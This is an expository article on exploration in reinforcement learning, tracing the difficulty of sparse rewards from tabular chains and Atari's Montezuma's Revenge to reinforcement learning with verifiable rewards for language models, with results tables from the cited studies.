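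A standard probability bound shows that for n branches at a level, d = 4 ln(n)/δ² features are enough to keep all the errors below δ. A tree with 50 binary choices has about 10^15 leaves, but for δ = 0.1 it needs only about 14,000 features. The same features work equally well wherever the reward is, so the agent can't use them to locate it. The agent still has to search the leaves one by one, which would take about 5.6 × 10^14 episodes on average even if it never repeated a leaf.

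If rewards or transitions are random, even exact features may not be enough. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári showed in 2021 that when the optimal Q-values are an exact weighted sum of known features, any algorithm may still need a number of samples exponential in the horizon or the number of features, whichever is smaller, even with a simulator that lets the agent start from any state. In the same year, Wang, Wang and Kakade proved an exponential lower bound for agents that learn from whole episodes, even if the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed margin. With such a margin, a simulator makes the number of samples needed polynomial, so the difficulty without one is reaching the informative states.

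Stronger assumptions make polynomial guarantees possible again. Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan proved one in 2020 for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities, and not just the optimal Q-values, are linear in the features. This condition is much more demanding, because every transition has to fit the features, including those that the best policy never uses. Their agent's bonus depends on how much data the agent has about a combination of features, so the bonus can be small for a state the agent has never visited. The regret then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

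### The price of computation

For a table, directed exploration takes little memory or computation. Q-learning with bonuses stores SAH values and a counter for each, and it does a fixed amount of work per action. Algorithms that learn a model need up to S²AH numbers for the transition probabilities. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 100, that is up to a billion numbers, compared with a million values for Q-learning. These algorithms also spend time planning, but MVP plans less often than those that plan after every episode. With 5,000 table entries and a million episodes, it plans at most about 100,000 times. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether an algorithm can have both the small memory of Q-learning and the optimal rate for every number of episodes.

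Visit counts are less useful in large environments. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1 and the bonuses are all about the same size. To direct its exploration, the agent needs some measure of how much it can infer about a new image from its past experience, and neural-network methods have to learn or approximate that measure.

Even when suitable features are available, optimism can take a lot of computation. For a general set of candidates, OCP has to solve optimisation problems at every step, and these may be intractable. If the candidates are weighted sums of features, the problems become linear programs, which can be solved efficiently in theory. Wen and Van Roy's worst-case bound on the work per step still grows like d^4.5, where d is the total number of weights. The 50-state corridor with 20 features per step has 1,000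 weights, which makes this factor alone about 3 × 10^13. Epsilon-greedy selection uses only one or two random numbers per step, whatever form the Q-values take.

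## What happens with neural networks and large environments?

In environments too large for a table, DQN trains a neural network that takes the latest frames of a game and outputs a Q-value for each action. The network's weights start at random, so the first Q-values are neither zero nor equal. With no ties to break, each state starts with a single highest-valued action, which is arbitrary.

In the lock, this can be worse than starting from zero. Suppose there are ten choices, ε is 0.1, and the favourite action is wrong in five of the ten states. The agent then opens the lock with probability 0.95^5 × 0.05^5, or about once in 4.1 million episodes. An agent that starts from zero and breaks ties at random opens it once in 1,024 episodes.

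Random initial weights can also make an agent seem better at exploring than it is, as in Deep Sea without shuffled actions. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar bias in River Swim, a test where the large reward lies upstream. A standard untrained network often gives higher values to larger inputs. With the usual numbering, this favours the correct action, so they reversed the numbering.

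In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so an update in one state changes the Q-values in others. This lets the agent generalise but, as with shared linear features, it can remove the agent's optimism about untried actions. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that optimistic initial values, which work well in a table, are difficult to extend to deep networks.

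### A greedy policy that keeps changing

An update can also change the greedy action (the one with the highest Q-value) in states that the update did not train on. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often this happens in Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for a version of DQN and about 6% for R2D2. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Over ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. In *Pong*, it kept changing in about 5% of states per update even after the agent's score had levelled off.

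To test whether this churn helps exploration, Schaul and colleagues trained the DQN version in four ways. Two of the agents chose actions with an old copy of the network, which they replaced only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. This removed most of the churn from their behaviour.

| Exploration after the first 2% of training | Result |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, with churn | Baseline |
| ε = 0, with churn | Often as good as the baseline |
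| ε = 0.01, little churn | Sometimes worse |
| ε = 0, little churn | Collapse in most games |

This is good evidence that churn provides much of the exploration that people had attributed to ε. Acting with an old copy of the network also delays the use of new knowledge, but a delay of 120,000 frames is negligible in a run of many millions. Replacing the old copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so the agents had more churn than they needed.

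Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues fixed the agent's training data, and when they trained the network on actual returns instead of its own estimates. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function. They think the most likely cause is noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

Unlike the isolated random actions of epsilon-greedy, churn changes the policy itself, so the agent may behave differently for several steps in a row. Schaul and colleagues think this consistency is necessary for deep exploration but may not be sufficient. For example, if churn picked the favourite action in every state of the ten-choice lock at random before each episode, the average wait would fall from 4.1 million episodes to 1,024. But it would still double with each extra choice, because nothing directs the changes towards actions the agent hasn't tried.

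Churn can also harm learning, and *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies how this happens and looks for remedies. If Schaul and colleagues are right, an agent with less churn may need to explore more in some other way.

### Deep Sea with a network

Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the idea behind RLSVI to neural networks. The network has several output layers, called heads, and each head estimates all the Q-values. The heads start from different random weights and learn from different targets. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random, and it acts greedily on that head's estimates for the whole episode.

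The agent needs only one head that overestimates an untried action at the edge of the explored region, because updates carry the high value back to the start, as in RLSVI. No head has to favour the right action everywhere, which would be exponentially unlikely in a long chain.

Osband and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN on chains of N states, with episodes of N + 9 steps. They estimate that an undirected agent needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to learn the best policy. For chains of 22 or more states, that is more than the 2,000 episodes they allowed. Only bootstrapped DQN kept learning as the chains grew longer.

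The most informative comparisons used the same network architecture. One agent picked a new head at every step, another followed the majority vote of all the heads, and neither explored deeply. Deep exploration therefore comes from following one head for a whole episode, rather than from network size or the number of episodes.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) included Deep Sea in bsuite, a collection of small tests for comparing agents. The grids had sides of 10, 12 and so on up to 50, and agents had 10,000 episodes on each. Acting at random takes an average of 4,096 episodes to find the reward on a grid with a side of 12 and 16,384 with a side of 14, so one would expect undirected agents to stop learning at about 14. Neither DQN nor A2C, an agent that adjusts its action probabilities directly, scaled to large grids. Bootstrapped DQN's learning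 time grew smoothly up to a side of 50.

O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern with a network of just 50 hidden units. K-learning and an agent that sampled from 20 networks both learned on large grids, while soft Q-learning did not. The learning times closely matched those of the tabular versions, so in this test the exploration method mattered much more than whether the agent used a table or a network.

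Bootstrapped DQN did less well when Wahab and colleagues removed the rewards from Deep Sea and counted the cells an agent visited in 10,000 episodes. It reached every cell on 30×30 and 35×35 grids, but not on larger ones. This is consistent with the bsuite result, because visiting every cell is a different task from learning the path to one corner. The ensemble may also have been too small, since Wahab and colleagues tried at most 20 value functions and cite evidence that the method needs a large ensemble.

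Two methods that add a novelty bonus to the reward also failed to cover the grids. Wahab and colleagues explain that such a bonus raises an action's value only after the agent has taken it, so it encourages the agent to repeat actions rather than try new ones. Their method, VBE, adds a bonus to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action. It trains extra networks to reproduce randomly generated Q-functions and uses the largest error, which tends to be high for untried actions, as the bonus. VBE visited all 1,275 reachable cells on the 50-by-50 grid, even with one extra network.

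### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game that Liu and Brunskill compared to a reset chain, became the best-known test of exploration in a large environment. The first reward is a key worth 100 points. To get it, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. A mistimed jump kills the player and undoes the progress.

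Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the probability of getting the key as the product of the probabilities of these five stages. If each stage succeeded one time in ten, all five would succeed one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that random actions produce a reward about once every half a million steps. That is about as often as in a reset chain with 18 binary choices.

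The comparison with a reset chain is approximate. The path to the key takes many more than 18 actions, but the player can often pause or step back without dying, and many sequences succeed, so a random agent eventually finds the first key. Later rewards are harder to reach because some are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration nevertheless scored 0 after 200 million frames in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Each action lasts four frames, so this is 50 million actions, in which a random agent would find the key about 100 times. Osband, Blundell and colleagues also report that their DQN agent never received a reward in that time. It lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first million actions, then followed an almost greedy policy. Its Q-values contained no information about the key, so it probably had the same problem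 as the agent with arbitrary favourites in the lock.

Bootstrapped DQN found the key after 20 million frames but scored only 100, because it did not learn properly from the experience. Better exploration alone was not enough, and the paper also cites unstable networks and long gaps between rewards as problems.

### Novelty bonuses for images

The first large improvement came from **pseudo-counts**, which *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced to replace visit counts in environments where states hardly ever repeat. A model estimates the probability of seeing each image. If one more look at an image raises its estimated probability from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is approximately

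$$\hat N \approx \frac{1}{\rho'/\rho-1}$$

If the probability doubles, the pseudo-count N̂ is 1, as if the agent had seen the image once. If it rises by only 1%, N̂ is 100. The agent receives a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂. A DQN agent using this bonus explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level and reached a best score of 6,600.

Random network distillation (RND) is simpler. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The predictions are poor for images unlike those the agent has already seen, so the error can serve as a bonus.

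Earlier methods based the bonus on the error in predicting the next image, but this rewards an agent for watching anything unpredictable, such as static on a television. Burda and colleagues tested agents with "sticky" actions, meaning the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose. With the earlier kind of bonus, the agent moved back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. RND avoids this problem because the output of its fixed network doesn't depend on chance.

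Their results on six games with rare rewards compare PPO, with and without RND, with average human players:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

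RND made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. PPO scored 2,497 in *Montezuma's Revenge* without a bonus, so DQN's score of 0 greatly understates what undirected exploration can achieve with another algorithm and more data. Most of these agents trained for 1.97 billion frames, about ten times as many as DQN. RND's average rose to 10,070 with eight times as many copies of the game running in parallel, so more data helped, but the comparison with PPO shows that the bonus helped too.

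An agent that received only the RND bonus, with no reward from the game, consistently found more than half the rooms. But Burda and colleagues say that their method can't coordinate decisions over long periods. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens one door and then disappears. To finish the level, the agent needs to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors for an immediate reward. The agent rarely did this because the bonus for saving keys was too small.

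### Games where the bonus doesn't help

New exploration methods often came with better learning algorithms and longer training, which made their scores hard to compare. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore added several exploration bonuses to the same Rainbow agent and trained each version for 200 million frames.

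In *Montezuma's Revenge*, epsilon-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts, one of the oldest bonuses tested, reached about 5,000 and did as well as the newer ones. But in five of the six other hard games, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy, which scored clearly higher than they did in *Gravitar*.

On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than epsilon-greedy in every game but one. RND and a bonus based on prediction errors only matched epsilon-greedy. An exploration bonus changes what the agent tries to maximise, so it can distract the agent from scoring when rewards are easy to find.

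The comparison is fair to the bonuses themselves, but not to every complete method. Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and they left out parts of the RND algorithm that were important for its original score. Still, their results cast doubt on the label "hard exploration game". Researchers had called these games hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy failed at them, but a stronger agent with the same exploration rule did much better in some. Their longer paper, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), concludes that good results in a single game may have obscured the pace of progress.

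Osband, Blundell and colleagues suggest that epsilon-greedy does well in so many Atari games because small rewards usually lie on the way to a high score. They argue that undirected exploration would be hopeless if dying brought a small immediate reward instead. Across 49 games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN, but the two methods' best scores were roughly similar.

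### Going back to a saved game

The highest scores come from agents that can restore a saved state of the game, which removes the main difficulty of a reset chain. Suppose an agent in the lock with 20 choices saves its position after every correct choice and reloads it after every mistake. It needs an average of two random guesses per choice, or about 40 in total, whereas an agent that always returns to the start needs about two million.

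Salimans and Chen trained an agent from saved states in a human demonstration. The agent started just before the end and moved its starting point back whenever it had learned to match the demonstration's score from there. In a simple reset chain, this made learning time grow with the square of the chain's length instead of exponentially. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 74,500 after about 50 billion frames. Its average score fell to 10,000 when the game used sticky actions, so it had relied heavily on the game's predictability.

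*Go-Explore* (2019) finds its own saved states. It keeps an archive of interestingly different situations, returns to a promising one and explores from there. This prevents "detachment", in which an agent loses track of a promising area before fully exploring it. *Go-Explore* suggests that detachment may largely explain bootstrapped DQN's score of 100. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version beat the human world record of 1.2 million points.

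In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan, in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, set the highest scores so far without game-specific knowledge. Their method, GowU, runs many copies of the game at once. Each copy repeats one random action for a short stretch, occasionally replacing it with another. When the player dies in one copy, that copy restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score, with ties broken in favor of the state least familiar according to RND. PPO then learns a policy from the best runs, working backwards from the end as in Salimans and Chen's method.

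The following scores for *Montezuma's Revenge* are averages from tests with sticky actions, although Go-Explore did its exploration in a predictable version of the game.

| Agent | Score | Restores saved states during training |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | No |
| MEME | 9,429 | No |
| BYOL-Hindsight | About 14,500 | No |
| Go-Explore, without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 | Yes |
| GowU followed by PPO | 196,312 | Yes |

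MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are among the strongest agents that explore by pursuing a novelty reward. The table suggests that restoring saved states is a great advantage, but the agents also differ in other ways. Mhammedi and Cohan tested one difference by no longer using RND to choose which copy to continue from, and exploration failed. The agent therefore needed a directed way of choosing where to explore next, in addition to saved states and random actions.

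Each of GowU's exploration runs in *Montezuma's Revenge* took 400 million frames and found a sequence worth 98,249 points on average. But each final policy was trained on ten such runs, or 4 billion frames, and the PPO phase took far more frames than the exploration. Mhammedi and Cohan also made some other tasks easier. In *Pitfall!*, where the final policies scored 101,972, they switched off the game's timer during exploration. In three tasks with a simulated robot hand, they added a reward for first touching the relevant object. The final policies succeeded in at least 95% of attempts at these tasks with only images as input. GowU needs a simulator because it restores saved states.

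### Current practice

*Montezuma's Revenge* is still difficult for agents without such resets. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) states that most novelty-based methods fail to score. Its method rewards an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction errors, and the agent began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its agent only in the game's first room, where the maximum score is 400.

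Most agents that learn Q-values still explore with epsilon-greedy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) both describe it as DQN's exploration rule. According to the survey, ε usually falls from 1 to a small value such as 0.05. In early Atari experiments, *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) tested several settings of Boltzmann selection and found none that matched epsilon-greedy with the best ε.

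Wahab and colleagues think convenience is one reason epsilon-greedy has lasted. It works with almost any algorithm that learns Q-values, whereas bootstrapped DQN requires a different network and more design decisions. The researchers designed VBE to be easy to add to existing agents, though it takes about twice the computation per step. VBE did better than bootstrapped DQN in all six Atari games they tried, but not consistently better than RND. They ran each agent only three times per game and didn't include epsilon-greedy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether VBE is worth using instead of epsilon-greedy.

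The details of exploration may hardly matter in many applications. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) compared four schedules for lowering ε in a simulated network. The schedule made no difference when there were 64 possible combinations of actions, but agents that kept ε high for longer did better when there were 1,024.

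## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from a softmax over the scores, the same formula that Boltzmann selection applies to Q-values. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. This pretraining produces the base model, which they often train further by reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, they mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes a complete answer and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 otherwise, however good the earlier steps were.

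Each answer is an episode, each token is an action, and only the last step can bring a reward. If there are A possible tokens and one correct answer of H tokens, a model that picks tokens uniformly at random succeeds with probability A^(−H). With 100,000 possible tokens and a ten-token answer, that probability is 10^(−50).

A pretrained model does far better because it gives sensible continuations higher probability. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions and the wording of the rest hardly matters. A model that gets each decision right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, like the agent guessing at the lock, while one that gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. But the probability of success still shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions. With 200 decisions at 90% each, it is below one in a billion.

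### When a question teaches the model something

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of k answers to each question and compares their rewards. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. If all k answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect on the model. When each sample is right with probability p, the group contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. (A group in which every answer is right has no effect either, but that matters only for easy questions.)

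| Success rate per sample (p) | Chance of a correct answer among 16 | Average number of groups until there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

If training returns to each question ten times, the model has a 0.016% chance of ever learning from a question it answers correctly one time in a million. With 1,000 such questions, it has about a 15% chance of learning from at least one. Larger groups don't help much, because the model still needs a million samples on average to get one correct answer.

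A rare success has a large effect. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it has an advantage of 3.9, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26.

### How far the comparison with epsilon-greedy goes

Like epsilon-greedy, GRPO keeps no record of what the model has tried. If the model has given the same wrong answer to a question 500 times and never a right one, those failures have not made it less likely to give that answer again. The model also samples each token separately, much as epsilon-greedy randomizes each action separately. But each token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so one unusual token can change the whole approach. An exploratory action in the lock does not have this lasting effect on the agent's later choices.

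The learning rule is different too. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it has no Q-values to pass back one step at a time. A single correct answer raises the probability of all its tokens at once. Before the first reward, a zero-initialised Q-learning agent acts uniformly at random, whereas a language model generates text as its base model does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the habits a model learns in pretraining make exploration possible but can also limit it. There are so many possible texts that an answer far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward. Training therefore tends to reinforce answers that the base model already favours.

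Training on some questions can even make exploration worse on others. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with drawing the same number of answers to the same training questions from the base model. GRPO solved questions faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. It also produced fewer distinct answers than the base model on the questions it had not solved. Those questions had contributed nothing to the reward signal, so Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spread from the solved questions through the shared weights.

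### How good the base model has to be

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the base model's head start by its **coverage** of good answers:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π\*(y | x) is the probability that the best policy gives answer y to question x, and π_base(y | x) is the same probability for the base model. If the best policy nearly always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, C_cov is about a million. C_cov is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one, so a low value means good coverage.

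When training includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model, the best policy can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so an answer that starts at one in a million could reach at most about 2%. With β = 0.001, the factor is e^1000, so the limit has no practical effect.

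Foster and colleagues count the answers an algorithm draws separately from the answers it checks. A method that only samples from its current policy and learns from the results can need on the order of C_cov draws and C_cov checks, up to the limit set by the penalty. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of checks, but not the number of draws. In their worst case, an algorithm can find the one hidden good answer either by drawing about C_cov answers from the base model or by trying different settings of the model's parameters, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features.

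The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. It draws many answers from the base model and, in its first phase, requests a reward only if an answer's features differ enough from those it has already checked. This is useful when each check takes an expert's time or a slow computation, but less so when a program can quickly compare a number with the known solution.

The theory assumes that training changes only a linear function of fixed features, as if all but the last layer of the network were frozen. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) makes a similar assumption and finds a similar barrier. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of checks their policy-gradient method needs grows like 1/α. If the base model is no better than uniform guessing, any algorithm that sees only the final reward may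 need on the order of A^H checks.

If a checker can determine after every token whether the answer is still on the right track, the number of checks needed grows like A × H rather than exponentially in H. For 20 choices between two options, that means about 40 checks instead of a million, the same reduction as for an agent that can save its position in the lock. Foster and colleagues obtain a related result for algorithms that can resume from a partial answer. Resuming is easy with a language model because the text so far is the whole state. A reliable checker for partial answers is much harder to build, since it has to identify a correct step in a solution that may not yet exist.

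Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated how often Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solves each problem in a standard mathematics test before and after this further training. On the hardest problems, both versions had an estimated success rate of zero. This fits the theory, although a limited number of samples can't distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one.

Pretraining usually provides some coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that learning to predict the next token implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage improves faster than the usual measure of prediction error.

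### Starting from no correct answers

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests what happens when the base model never succeeds. The task is to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never solved this version, and training it with a variant of GRPO, using five answers per question, made no progress.

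Three more elaborate methods also stayed at zero. The first, VinePPO, rewards each step of an answer by how much it raises the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If none of the completions succeeds, both estimates are zero and so is the reward. The second method estimates progress with a different model. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied models that could solve the hard task 65% and 85% of the time. This produced nonzero rewards for many steps, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The third method encourages variety by rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts. On a small graph, where the base model already succeeded about 20% of the time, all four methods worked.

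Adding easier graphs to the training data solved the problem without any change to the algorithm, but only if the easier graphs taught the right skill:

| Graphs mixed with the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Learned |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Not learned |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Not learned |
| All three kinds | Learned |

When trained on graphs with only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. When trained on graphs with two-node branches, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. Neither strategy works on the hard graphs. Training on a mix of all the available difficulties removed the need to know in advance which would help. This resembles the hallway example of Xu and colleagues, in which a policy for a nearer goal brings the agent close to the next one. The experiment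 covers one small model and one artificial task, so it is unclear how well mixing difficulties works for mathematics or programming.

Partial credit can also provide a first signal. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a small programming language based on a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. They then rewarded each program by the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

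Test cases give the model information that the final reward doesn't contain, which may be why they helped where VinePPO's step rewards did not. Rewarding the model for passing some of them happened to lead it towards a full solution. On a harder family of problems, the share of test cases passed rose a little, but the model never wrote a complete solution. Practice on related problems could replace partial credit, but again only some of them worked. Training on one family that involves recognising patterns led to near-complete success, while training on a similarly difficult family that involves comparing numbers did not.

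Partial credit can help even when the starting success rate is above zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions with a search tool. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in all three runs, even when the test counted only exact matches.

### New solutions or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR finds solutions the base model could not reach or only sharpens the model, meaning it makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) still described this as an active debate in October 2026. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If training only sharpens, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays the same or falls.

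Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In their most detailed experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 450 steps:

| Problems | Samples per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1 | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Used in training | 256 | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New | 1 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| New | 256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |

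On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 with repeated sampling. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success, because Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school-level questions and found at least one valid solution for 24. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when its sampling temperature was raised until its answers were as varied.

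*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result. With 64 samples on each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, and the trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had missed. The developers therefore cancelled a planned longer training run. They caution that 30 problems is a small sample and that they didn't test recipes designed for prolonged training, which other researchers credit with expanding the set of problems a model can solve.

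Some of the gain may not need training at all. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du that matched RLVR by resampling from the base model in favour of answers to which it gives high probability. But *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, comparing training on the task reward with training that only sharpens the model's distribution, making likely answers more likely. Sharpening alone brought limited gains and was unstable, while the task reward helped much more. This shows that the reward adds information about which answers are right, but not that the model found answers it could never have sampled before training.

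Sun and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence for discovery, because the model went from no solutions in 128 attempts per problem to solving the whole family. But the base model's true success rate may not have been zero. They tested 100 problems, or 12,800 attempts in total, and a model with a success rate of one in 100,000 would probably fail on all of them.

Other evidence for discovery comes from tests with fewer samples. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models were first trained on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened the models. These results show large practical gains, but tests with 16 or 32 samples can't rule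 out sharpening, because the base model in Yue and colleagues' experiments often caught up only after tens or hundreds of samples.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of samples. But a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a base model can in principle produce any answer of permitted length, unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely tokens. Under this definition, raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in two would count as sharpening, even though nobody could in practice have found the solution by sampling the base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even uniform guessing would succeed with enough samples, so they limit their test to sample counts that are practical today.

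Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger systems and training runs of the leading companies.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Counting visits to states doesn't work for text, because almost every partial answer is new. As in a tree where every path has its own leaf, the model would have to search exponentially many sequences. Song and colleagues instead count final answers. Their base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even with many samples. If the model has given answer a to question x N(x, a) times, it receives a bonus proportional to

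$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

To stop the model from collecting bonuses just by writing odd final answers, they apply the update only to the reasoning before the answer.

With this bonus, the model solved more of the training questions but did not consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it spent too much time returning to wrong answers. An action with a random reward may need to be tried many times, but a single check shows that an answer is wrong, so there is no reason to try it again. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more often. This version improved results on both training and new questions.

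A bonus for answers that have been rare throughout training doesn't guarantee variety at any one time, since the model could give the same rare answer in every sample. Song and colleagues also tried penalising repeated answers within a group of samples. On unsolved questions, this raised the average number of distinct answers among eight samples from 4.8 to 5.4. Models trained with the penalty solved fewer training questions than those trained with the count-based bonus, but their answers were more varied at the end of training.

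Other methods measure novelty in the text itself. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the network's internal activations as features and gives larger bonuses to answers whose features differ from those of earlier answers, much like the bonuses for linear features. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other attempts, including rewards for uncertainty in the choice of tokens and a version of random network distillation, the method that helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

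Some recent methods mainly preserve variety among correct answers. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) points out that GRPO gives equal credit to equally rewarded answers, so a common solution gets more credit in total than a rare one. The paper's method redistributes the credit according to how surprising each answer is and how often the model solves the question. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct answers that differ from one another and also restarts from promising partial answers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised pass@1 by about 5 percentage points and pass@16 by about 7 compared with GRPO. Rewarding variety among correct answers can't help when none of the model's answers to a question are correct, but restarting from partial answers might.

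A novelty bonus can also distract from the task, as it can in Atari games. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) added a random network distillation bonus directly to the reward. The model's answers became more varied, but it did worse on tests of general knowledge. The paper proposes training two copies of the base model instead. The first explores with the bonus, and a filter passes only its successful answers to the second, which is the one people will use. This protects the second copy from the bonus's side effects, but that copy learns nothing from a question until the first has solved it at least once.
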